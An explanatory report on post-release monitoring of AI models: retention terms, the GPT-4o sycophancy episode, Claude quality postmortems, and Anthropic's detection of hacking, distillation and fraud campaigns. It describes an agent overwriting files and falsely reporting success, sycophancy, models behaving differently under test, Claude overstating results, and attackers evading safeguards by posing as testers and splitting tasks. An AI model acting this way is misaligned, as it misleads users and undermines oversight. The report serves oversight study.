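# What AI developers learn about their models after release, and what they miss

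## What a developer can see after a model is released

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not choose what people use their large language models for after release. A developer learns how its model behaves partly from the text and usage records that pass through its own computers, where software can scan them. Other information arrives only if someone sends it. Anthropic's web page on its safety practices lists a form for reporting security flaws, a bug bounty programme that pays outsiders for finding them, an email address for users' safety reports, and informal contact with researchers. How much a developer learns from either source depends heavily on how the customer gets the model.

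A prompt is what a user sends to a model, and the response, or output, is what the model sends back. An API (application programming interface) lets one company's software send prompts to another company's model without a chat window. A classifier is a program, often a small model, that labels text or a request with a category such as "cyberattack". If the label is worrying, the classifier attaches a flag, which marks the exchange or the account for further attention. People can attach flags too. Retention means storing prompts and responses after the model has answered, and the retention window is how long the company keeps them before deleting them.

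Telemetry is the data a service records about its own use, such as request times, volumes, errors, account details and calls to outside tools. The essay *OpenAI's Telemetry* divides it into logs of single events, traces that follow one request through the parts of a system, and metrics such as response time. A company can delete the full text of a conversation and still hold telemetry showing when the conversation took place, how long it lasted and which account paid for it.

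### One request, five routes

Suppose a bookkeeper asks a model to match a month of invoices against bank payments without changing the original files. The model is working as an agent, meaning it can open and change files as well as answer questions. It overwrites three of the originals and then reports that the job went fine, and the bookkeeper notices nothing. What could the developer find out a week later?

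A developer can see quite a lot when someone uses its own consumer app. A ChatGPT conversation stays in the user's account until the user deletes it, and OpenAI then normally erases it within 30 days, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Claude's app follows the same pattern, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, but Anthropic keeps text that an automatic classifier has flagged as breaking the rules for up to two years, the classifier's scores for up to seven, and anything attached to user feedback for five. Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user picks another period. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* also lists many kinds of data besides conversations, including the model's thinking steps, device identifiers, crash reports and approximate location.

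Privacy settings can shorten the time a developer keeps a chat. OpenAI may keep a "temporary" chat for up to 30 days. Google keeps a Gemini chat for 72 hours if the user has turned off activity saving, but can keep it for up to three years if the user sends feedback about it.

The bookkeeper may use the model only through accounting software, whose maker pays for API access. The developer's account details then describe the software company, and only that company knows who she is. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, describes how a model's host, an application's provider, its users and the people it affects each hold a different part of the information. The developer still has the text for a while. By default, OpenAI records API prompts, responses and classifier outputs in abuse monitoring logs, which it keeps for up to 30 days. Anthropic's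 usual limit is also 30 days, with the same extensions for flagged text and feedback as in its consumer app (*How long do you store my organization’s data?*). For the Gemini API, the period is 55 days (Google, *Abuse monitoring*).

Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, also sell access to models that other firms developed. What the developer can see then depends on who runs the model. Microsoft itself runs OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud. It tells customers that their prompts and outputs are not available to OpenAI, and its own software and employees do the checking. Anthropic, however, operates Claude on Azure and processes the data, as Microsoft explained when it launched the service. InfoQ (2026) reported that the automatic safeguards can pass flagged content to Anthropic's safety team.

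Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers models through a service called Bedrock. For Claude Fable 5 and its successors on Bedrock, AWS stores prompts and responses for up to 30 days and may have its own staff review them, but it does not share them with Anthropic, according to AWS's *Data retention*. For abuse detection on most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, according to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, so it would keep nothing from an ordinary invoice job for that purpose.

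On its cloud, Google logs all prompts and responses for the Claude Fable and Mythos models and for OpenAI's flagship GPT models, and keeps them for up to 30 days. It is less clear who can see the Claude logs. Google tells customers that they must enable sharing of Fable 5 data with Anthropic, but *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, published by Anthropic, says the retained data stays in Google's cloud. These statements could both be true if Anthropic's tools scan the logs there. Google does mention that model providers run automated tools on the logs, but this explanation is still a guess.

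When a customer has a zero data retention (ZDR) contract, the developer loses most of the information it would otherwise get through the API. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises not to retain prompts or responses after it has processed a request. Classifiers still run, but they check each interaction separately. Under its own ZDR contracts, Anthropic keeps the classifier results and reserves the right to store text when necessary to comply with the law or combat misuse. Since June 2026, it has also required 30 days of retention by default for its most capable models. Usage data remains available too. When Google's cloud sells OpenAI's models under ZDR, it still records response times and token counts (tokens are the word fragments companies use to measure usage), according to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. So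 a week after the invoice job, the developer might know that a particular account sent a long request on a Tuesday afternoon and that no classifier flagged it.

Finally, the bookkeeper's firm may have downloaded a model with open weights, meaning the developer has published its parameters so that anyone can run it. OpenAI's gpt-oss models are an example. The prompt never leaves the firm's machines, so the developer learns of the overwritten files only if somebody tells it.

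The table sets out the five routes under the terms of 2026.

| Route | Who holds the text | Who holds the account details | Automatic checks | What the developer can look up after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | The developer | The developer | The developer's classifiers | The whole chat, flags and account. Exception: Gemini with activity saving off (72 hours, per Google) |
| Developer's own API | The developer: up to 30 days at OpenAI and Anthropic, 55 at Google; longer if flagged | The developer for the paying customer; the customer for its own users | The developer's classifiers | Text, flags and the paying customer's account |
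| Cloud reseller | Usually the cloud company; Anthropic for Claude on Azure | Mainly the cloud company | The cloud company's classifiers, in some cases the developer's too | No text for OpenAI models on Azure or Claude on Bedrock; text for Claude on Azure unless the customer has ZDR; unclear for Claude Fable on Google's cloud |
| Zero data retention | The customer | The developer | Classifiers that judge one interaction at a time | Account, usage volumes and classifier results. No text, with narrow exceptions such as images flagged as possible child sexual abuse |
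| Downloaded copy | Whoever runs it | Whoever runs it | None, unless whoever runs it adds some | Nothing |

Google both develops the Gemini models and sells them through its own cloud, but for most of them it stores prompts only after a classifier has found something suspicious. It keeps these prompts for up to 90 days, and by default exempts customers who have negotiated a master agreement from this storage.

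### Five stages at which a signal can disappear

To learn from the text it holds, a developer has to record an event, keep the record, examine it, recognise what happened and act on it. If the bookkeeper's request comes through the API, the developer starts out with nearly everything it needs, but each of these stages can still fail.

An agent changes a file by writing a command that other software carries out. The command is part of the model's output, so it goes into the developer's log, along with the instruction to leave the original files alone. If the agent were using a downloaded copy of the model, the developer would not receive this record.

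The bookkeeper discovers the damage six weeks later, at the end of the quarter, and complains. OpenAI and Anthropic would normally have deleted the exchange by then, but Google would still have it for another 13 days.

A developer may keep a log that nobody examines. Suppose a user of accounting software built on a developer's model complains about an invoice job while the log still exists, but she complains to the software's maker, which does not tell the developer. Nobody opens the log. Under its API policy, Google may send a project to human reviewers if it consistently shows suspicious activity, but one invoice job does not look suspicious.

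A reviewer who opens the record, perhaps as part of a random sample, might not recognise the fault, because the record shows a routine task that ended with a report of success. To spot the fault, the reviewer would have to compare one file command with a sentence that the bookkeeper wrote many steps earlier.

A reviewer who catches the problem may still be unable to act on it, because the reviewer's team suspends abusive accounts and here there is no account to suspend. Unless someone passes the finding to whoever trains the model and has the authority to change it, the next version may well do the same thing.

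Losses compound across the five stages. If, hypothetically, 80% of events survived each stage, only about a third would survive all five (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). A developer that doubled its retention window would improve only one stage.

### Misuse and misbehaviour

The overwritten invoices are an example of misbehaviour, because the model acted against its user's or developer's intent, whether through a defect or through behaviour it learned in training. Misuse is when a person uses a model to cause harm or in a way that breaks the developer's rules. If the bookkeeper's colleague asked the same model for invoices from a nonexistent supplier to defraud the firm, that would be misuse, and the model would be doing what its user wanted. A single event can involve both. If a fraudster hid instructions to the model in an invoice and the model followed them, it would be misbehaving towards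 the bookkeeper because of the fraudster's misuse.

Misuse is usually the easier of the two to label, because the evidence tends to be in the request. A developer can write down what it forbids, collect examples and train a classifier on them. Google says its automated systems for the Gemini API scan for content including hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Misuse can still go undetected if someone spreads it over many innocent-looking requests or accounts. Finding it then requires examining the requests together, which is called cross-request detection.

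Developers have no standard list of signs that a model has quietly done the wrong thing. Overwriting a file can be correct in one task and a serious fault in another, depending on what the user wanted, which the user may not have fully stated. The model's final message may also be false. The developer can see the commands the model ran but has to infer what the user wanted, while the user may not have watched the commands at all.

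The developers' terms also make it easier to study customer misuse than model misbehavior. Anthropic keeps text longer when a classifier flags it as violating the Usage Policy, which sets rules for customers. If the model misbehaves but the customer follows the rules, Anthropic keeps the API exchange for the ordinary 30 days, unless the user sends feedback. Google says it uses its API abuse logs only to enforce policy, which would seem to rule out searching them for the model's own mistakes. The terms for consumer apps allow more review of the model's behavior. For example, Google has human reviewers read a subset of Gemini chats and judge whether the responses were inaccurate, low-quality or harmful.

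Developers also want automatic checks to cover misbehaviour by the model itself. In August 2026, OpenAI argued for examining related interactions together. Its examples included people coordinating across accounts, which is misuse, and an agent that keeps going after its user has told it to stop, which is model misbehaviour.

### Why tests before release are not enough

Stein and Dunlop argued in 2024 that a developer cannot find all of this in the laboratory, because a system's performance may change when people use it in a new setting or connect it to other tools, such as a web browser. They also argued that nobody can foresee every use, such as interactions between two AI systems. A developer could write a test with invoices and an instruction to leave the originals alone, but it could not write one for every accounting program, file layout and half-explained request that customers will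 bring.

Even tests of the right kind can miss rare faults. Suppose a model overwrites protected files once in every 10,000 tasks. A developer that runs 1,000 test tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failures. If customers then run a million of these tasks a day, the fault occurs about a hundred times a day.

A model may act differently when it appears to be under test. Test scenarios often have telltale features, such as made-up company names, unusually tidy folders, or an obvious temptation. A model whose behaviour depends on such cues could leave protected files alone in every test and still overwrite them in a real office. Running ten times as many similar tests would only make the developer more confident, wrongly, that the files were safe.

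## User ratings and complaints: GPT-4o in April 2025 and Claude in late summer 2025

Users run into faults that a developer's tests don't cover, and they can report them with the thumbs-down button, through a feedback form or in public posts. Under Anthropic's privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, the company may store the whole conversation when a user rates one answer, so an employee may be able to see what the user was reacting to. A complaint on Reddit or X includes only what the user chose to share.

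In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each exposed users to faults that their own tests had missed. Each then published a postmortem, an engineering account of what went wrong and why nobody stopped it earlier.

### The GPT-4o update

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The company expected users to find the change subtle and did not announce it. Over the weekend, according to BusinessGhana's *Why ChatGPT became too sycophantic*, users posted screenshots of ChatGPT applauding dangerous decisions and ideas. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear even when it is false or bad for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive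 actions.

OpenAI trains GPT-4o updates first on examples of good responses and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to prompts, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and how fresh its data was. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

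Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns with those for the old version. These users seemed to like the update.

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users and sensitive subjects such as suicide. The company measured hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, so most kinds of model misbehaviour could not stop a release. No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

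The expert testers who spend time talking to each new model came closest to catching the fault. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because a few testers were uneasy about it. It launched the update, and later said this was "the wrong call". The decision is easy to understand, because the A/B test supplied numbers, while the testers could not say how large the problem was or exactly what it was. OpenAI had recorded and examined their warning before any ordinary user complained, but had not recognised what it meant.

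After the launch, OpenAI watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, for two days. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI does not say how much it learned from public complaints and how much from its own data. But the screenshots had one clear advantage over counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because people who were not being flattered could read the flattering responses.

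### When a rating is both the reward and the test

A developer that trains on ratings and then uses ratings to judge the result can make a fault look like an improvement. A simple model shows how. Let R be the average rating, U the real usefulness of the responses, F the amount of flattery, and w the amount by which flattery raises ratings:

R = U + wF

OpenAI found that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", so training on that feedback rewards a model for flattery as well as usefulness. If flattery is easier to learn, training may increase it even if that makes the model somewhat less useful.

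Suppose a drop in usefulness lowers the average rating by 2 points and extra flattery raises it by 5. The average rises by 3, so the new model looks better in the A/B test. A larger test would not help, because it would only measure the 3-point gain more precisely. Training harder on the ratings could improve the test result while making the model worse.

GPT-4o's case was less simple than this because OpenAI also used other reward signals and A/B measures. But side-by-side preferences and usage patterns also depend on what users like, so they may have the same bias. To detect flattery, a developer needs a measure that flattery can't improve, such as how often the model agrees with a user's false claims.

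*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with users who tire of being praised, but it may not help with those who come to depend on the praise, because they could stay satisfied for months.

Thumbs-down ratings have less of this problem. OpenAI says they usually mean that something went wrong, and a developer can read the conversation to check. A thumbs-up is much weaker evidence that nothing went wrong. The bookkeeper whose agent overwrote three invoices and reported success might well have pressed thumbs-up, and training on her rating would then reward the false report.

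OpenAI's remedies partly addressed this circularity. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and allow behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, to block a release. It also committed to blocking launches based on testers' judgement, even when A/B results look good. It said it would introduce an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try a model and comment on it before launch, and would announce even subtle updates.

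### Three overlapping bugs in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the decline in the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025 to three separate bugs in the systems that run the model. The company serves Claude on three kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each needs its own software, but users are supposed to get equally good answers from all of them.

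The first problem was a routing error. From August 5, it sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version able to take in a million tokens at once. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests across its servers caused many more to be misrouted. In the worst hour, on August 31, the share reached 16%.

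On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured some of its TPU servers, and the models occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users received Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English answer, or code with obvious syntax errors. The error affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

The third bug affected sampling, the step at which the system picks the next token. A language model assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software then chooses from among the most likely ones. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find those tokens. Parts of the calculation used different numerical precision, so they could produce different results for which token was most probable, and sometimes the most probable token was excluded. Anthropic had added a workaround for a related symptom in December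 2024. Its engineers removed the workaround in late August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the root cause, but this exposed a deeper bug in the approximate method.

According to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, the sampling bug meant that the same prompt could get a good response one time and a bad one the next. The bug's behaviour also changed when engineers turned on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and thought it had probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company could not reproduce the problem on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

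### Why the complaints looked contradictory

Some users reported worse answers from Claude in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. It began to investigate late in the month, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

Users' complaints conflicted because they had not all encountered the same bug. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Even a low error rate per request could produce that figure. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, someone who sent 45 independent requests would have about a 30% chance of at least one error. The requests were not independent, however, since a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. One programmer could therefore be affected repeatedly while a colleague noticed nothing. The routing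 error was rarer for customers who reached Claude through Amazon's cloud, where it affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests at its peak. On Google's cloud the figure was below 0.0004%.

Users were also better at spotting the decline than at explaining it. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes developers sharing examples of poor answers on Reddit, X and YouTube, and speculation that Anthropic was throttling Claude or had quietly changed its models. Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load. No single change had affected everybody, so an engineer who took the complaints literally would have looked for the wrong cause.

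It was also reasonable to doubt the complaints. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, noted that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. He was writing about an exception, in which Opus 4.1 gave worse answers to some requests over a period of 56.5 hours. When reports rose sharply on August 29, Anthropic had no systematic way to connect them with recent infrastructure changes, and its staff did not immediately link them to that day's load-balancing change.

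Anthropic said its evaluations had failed to capture what users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Rare faults are also hard to see in an average score. If misrouting made a correct answer 10 percentage points less likely, a model that normally scores 80% on a 500-question test would lose less than half a question on average with 0.8% of requests misrouted. With 16% misrouted, it would lose eight questions, or 1.6 percentage points, but chance alone typically moves such a score by up to about 1.8 points. A test that bypassed the faulty routing would show no loss.

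Some engineers thought additional ordinary software tests would have helped. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. His objection seems strongest for the sampling bug, since a program can check whether sampling has kept the most likely token. It is weaker for the routing error, because a request might go to the wrong server even if every server passes its own tests.

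Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic's internal controls limit when engineers may read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback. Engineers therefore could not simply search bad responses for a pattern, even though the company had recorded the evidence in many cases. They also had limited time before records were deleted. Under Anthropic's current standard 30-day limit on keeping API text, an exchange from August 5 would be deleted on September 4, the day the company corrected the routing.

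Removing the controls would have exposed millions of people's conversations to speed up a repair. Anthropic instead promised better tools for investigating the feedback users submit. It also developed more sensitive evaluations, said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers, and added a check for unexpected characters. It switched to the exact sampling method, which is slightly less efficient.

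### Claude Code in spring 2026

Less than six months later, users began complaining that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again identified three causes, this time in the product built around the model.

On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from "high" to "medium" because long pauses had made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown that the medium setting slightly lowered intelligence and greatly shortened waits on most tasks. On March 26, to make old sessions cheaper to resume, it began deleting the model's earlier reasoning after an hour without activity. The deletion was meant to happen once, but a bug repeated it at every later turn. Claude kept editing files without the record of why it had started, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. On April 16, Anthropic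 told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in a final response. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance.

The times from release to repair do not show a steady improvement:

| Fault | Reached users | Repair or withdrawal | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | April 24, 2025 | April 28 (rollback began) | 4 |
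| Claude routing error | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 |
| Claude corrupted output | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 |
| Claude sampling bug, Haiku 3.5 | August 25, 2025 | September 4 | 10 |
| Claude Code, less reasoning by default | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 |
| Claude Code, deleted reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 |
| Claude Code, length limits | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 |

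The 34 days are not quite comparable with the rest, because Anthropic had made that change deliberately and explained it inside the product, and then took a month to decide it had been a mistake. The bug that deleted reasoning is a better test of whether the company had become quicker at finding bugs, and the result is discouraging. Anthropic's evaluations and its employees' own use of the product did not reproduce the problem at first. Two unrelated experiments interfered, one running only inside the company and the other suppressing the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic again found early complaints hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

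One improvement was that Anthropic, by its own account, could immediately confirm that its API and the systems that run the model were unaffected. This ruled out the part of the service that had failed in 2025. It may mean that the earlier repairs worked and the next faults arose elsewhere.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reported that Anthropic's early messages had implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users said they felt "gaslit", and several said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic disputed the charge that it had not been open, pointing to its public list of changes and detailed postmortem.

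Nolan also cited two outside measurements. Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had found a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code. The security firm Veracode found that the newly released Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. The Veracode figures are poor evidence of a sudden decline because they compare different models and differ by only one percentage point. Kennedy's figure describes a change over time, but it comes from one firm's own work.

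Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the exact public build of Claude Code. It also said it would test every system prompt change on each model and more gradually release changes that might reduce intelligence.

### Who complains, and about what

Programmers were prominent in both Claude episodes. They use the product for hours a day, their code often fails visibly, and many know how to write a useful bug report. Someone who asks Claude a single question about a tenancy agreement has no earlier answer to compare with the one they get.

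A small group of users can account for most of the complaints. Suppose a fault affects a million people, 1% of whom are programmers. If one in 20 programmers reports it, and one in 5,000 of the other users, the developer receives 500 reports from programmers and 198 from the other 990,000 people. The developer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the fault mainly concerned code.

It is also hard to know what users think when they don't complain. After Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning level, it added several notices showing people how to raise it again, yet most users stayed on "medium". They may have been content with the faster answers, or they may never have thought about the setting. Anthropic restored the higher default after more customers objected, but it could not tell from the majority's behaviour whether those customers were typical.

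Developers can look for annoyance that users do not formally report. *Anthropic leak reveals Claude Code tracking user frustration* describes leaked software that searched prompts for swearing and other signs of frustration. Such a search works only if the user has noticed that something is wrong. Analysing many conversations together can reveal other patterns.

Users often cannot tell when a model is giving them worse help. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that deliberately weakened its help with cutting-edge AI development, without telling the person asking. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers protested within hours, but they were reacting to a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, the document in which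 Anthropic describes its safety testing. The company apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible.

Anthropic knew about that weakening because it had designed it. An accidental fault could look the same from outside, with a plausible but inferior answer to three of every 10,000 requests, but no system card would mention it.

Ratings can also miss harms that please the person they affect. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, first reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked the sycophantic GPT-4o for affirmations celebrating hunger, which it supplied. The tester was alarmed because they were not ill, but someone who wanted that encouragement might have rated the answer highly. Ratings are also nearly useless for detecting misuse, since a fraudster who gets a convincing fake invoice has no reason to press thumbs-down. Victims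 might complain, but they usually have no account with the developer and may not know that anyone used a model.

When users do notice misbehaviour, their complaints have succeeded where extensive internal checks failed. The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic credited users' reports with helping it find the faults in both 2025 and 2026, and in 2026 it singled out people who had used the /feedback command or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce. At OpenAI, by contrast, expert testers had sensed that something was wrong but could not persuade the company to wait. Within three days of the start of the rollout, the public had supplied the examples the testers lacked.

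## Abuse monitoring: how hacking campaigns run on Claude were found

Hackers who get working code from Claude have no reason to report it, so Anthropic has to look for this kind of misuse itself, which developers call abuse monitoring. It often starts when a classifier flags a suspicious request. Investigators then look for other accounts that belong to the same people, read stored conversations to see what they were doing, and ban the accounts. They may also warn the victims, the authorities or other AI companies. Engineers then turn what the investigators learned into a new detection rule, so that software can catch similar activity sooner.

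Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team investigates hacking campaigns run on Claude and publishes some of its findings. The team usually gives far more detail about what the attackers did than about how it noticed them.

### The operation against about fifty organisations

One case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is an espionage operation by Chinese-speaking users who probably lived in Changsha. They targeted about fifty organisations, including schools, hospitals, energy companies, banks and government agencies. They copied student data from an education technology company, broke into a retailer's live systems, and obtained citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

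A lead agent divided the work among many other agents, which ran at the same time. The operators' system saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions, so each new session could continue where an earlier one stopped. Some of the agents kept working while the operators were away.

A classifier that checks one request at a time may miss an operation like this, because an agent given a small task may never receive the information that would make the task look criminal. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) uses the operation to illustrate why detection needs to look across requests.

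Anthropic does not say how long the operation had been running or what first drew its attention to it. It could have been a classifier, a victim or a tip from another company. The operation probably lasted at least a month, because one part of it, a search for unknown flaws in network equipment, produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a single month. Anthropic ended all the cases in its report between December 2025 and August 2026, but those dates don't show when any of them began.

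Anthropic also doesn't explain how it linked the accounts, though the operators' shared tools and infrastructure may have revealed the connection. Nor does it say how it learned that two of them were undergraduates at a university in Hunan and that one was interviewing for a job at a Chinese security firm. In an Iranian case from the same report, users hid their location but told Claude where they worked. One guess is that the students were similarly careless about what they told Claude.

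Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring to catch related activity. It says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate in all its hacking cases, but it does not say whether it warned the fifty organisations.

The signal therefore made it through all five stages, but the operators already had the student and citizen records by the time Anthropic acted. Without a start date, nobody outside the company can tell whether Anthropic caught them within days or after several months.

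### What gave away the 2025 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group was sponsored by the Chinese state and succeeded in a handful of the intrusions. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

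The attackers told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. This worked long enough to launch the campaign, but "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. Anthropic does not explain which measurement crossed which threshold, or how long detection took.

Some of the evidence came from the rate of requests and the amount of text going in and out, which a company can measure without reading the text itself. At the campaign's peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human hacker could match. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this the next day.) The attackers also fed in far more data than Claude wrote back, a sign that it was sifting through stolen material instead of explaining things to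 a person. But an ordinary coding agent working on a large program also sends rapid requests and reads much more than it writes, so someone still has to find out what the requests are for.

The investigation took ten days, and Anthropic's staff used Claude to help analyse the enormous amount of data. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where appropriate and coordinated with the authorities. Banning the first account stops part of an attack but warns everyone else involved, while waiting to find the other accounts gives the attackers more time to steal.

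Afterwards the company improved its classifiers for detecting hacking and began prototyping systems to catch autonomous attacks early. It has not said whether either measure helped expose the operation against fifty organisations.

The investigation also revealed that Claude often overstated its findings to the attackers and sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work. These users were unlikely to report such problems to Anthropic.

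### Where an investigation starts

The two espionage cases are compared below with four others from the September 2026 report.

| Case | First signal | What connected the accounts | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Sustained activity | Not stated | Banned accounts over ten days, notified affected organisations |
| Operation against about fifty organisations | Not stated | Not stated | Banned accounts, added monitoring |
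| Virus research through an unauthorised platform | A classifier blocked a request | Not stated | Banned accounts, told other AI labs and governments |
| Pro-Russian radio content in the Central African Republic | A tip from outside investigators | Only one account | Banned it, built automatic detection |
| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | A tip from OpenAI | Only one account | Banned it, built new detection |
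| Briefings on Chinese dissidents | Not stated | Shared infrastructure | Banned accounts, began mapping a wider network |

The virus case shows most fully how one flag can lead to an investigation. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about altering the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes spread. The classifier blocked every exchange associated with the request, but Anthropic still looked further because it was worried that the applicants planned to do the work at a military research institute.

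Investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Some of its traffic went through a zero data retention service, which hid the content. Anthropic banned the accounts it had found and worked with partners to take down the networks relaying the requests, but the operator was back within days.

That classifier worked because the request itself was suspicious. In another case, Anthropic found that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but its safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work into smaller pieces. The developer also used free accounts spread over 16 organisations, so a system that counted refusals per account might have found only a few on each.

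Some abuse involves no request that Claude would have reason to refuse. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on its dating apps, and over two weeks in April 2026 these personas chatted with at least 25,000 users who had been promised human company. Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and Anthropic says the deception was not visible in any single exchange. Recognising the fraud required knowing what the studio was telling its customers.

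### What account data can reveal

Investigators can learn a lot from records of who paid, where they connected from and when. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of extracting Claude's abilities on an industrial scale through distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from doing it with Claude, and Anthropic does not sell Claude in China.

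Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three companies generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million, Moonshot AI for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could produce through legitimate use.

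The accounts looked much more suspicious together than separately. The ones that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. If accounts A and B pay with the same card, and B and C connect from the same rented server, an investigator can treat all three as one possible group and look for a fourth account that becomes busy whenever A goes quiet.

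Anthropic used request metadata (data about a request other than its text) to trace some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. It also matched other metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Besides account data, Anthropic looked at what the prompts asked for and found variations of the same request arriving tens of thousands of times. From account data alone, a distillation campaign might look like a company that resells Claude to many customers. One network in the February case had more than 20,000 accounts and mixed its extraction traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

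Outsiders have to take much of the attribution on trust. Anthropic competes with these companies and used the case to argue for restricting chip exports to China. However, it says that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

A link between accounts is also weak evidence of what each account did. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were building software for attack drones, and eight of the nine had done only ordinary freelance work. Accounts that share an internet connection may also be unrelated, since thousands of strangers may use the same VPN, a service that hides a user's location.

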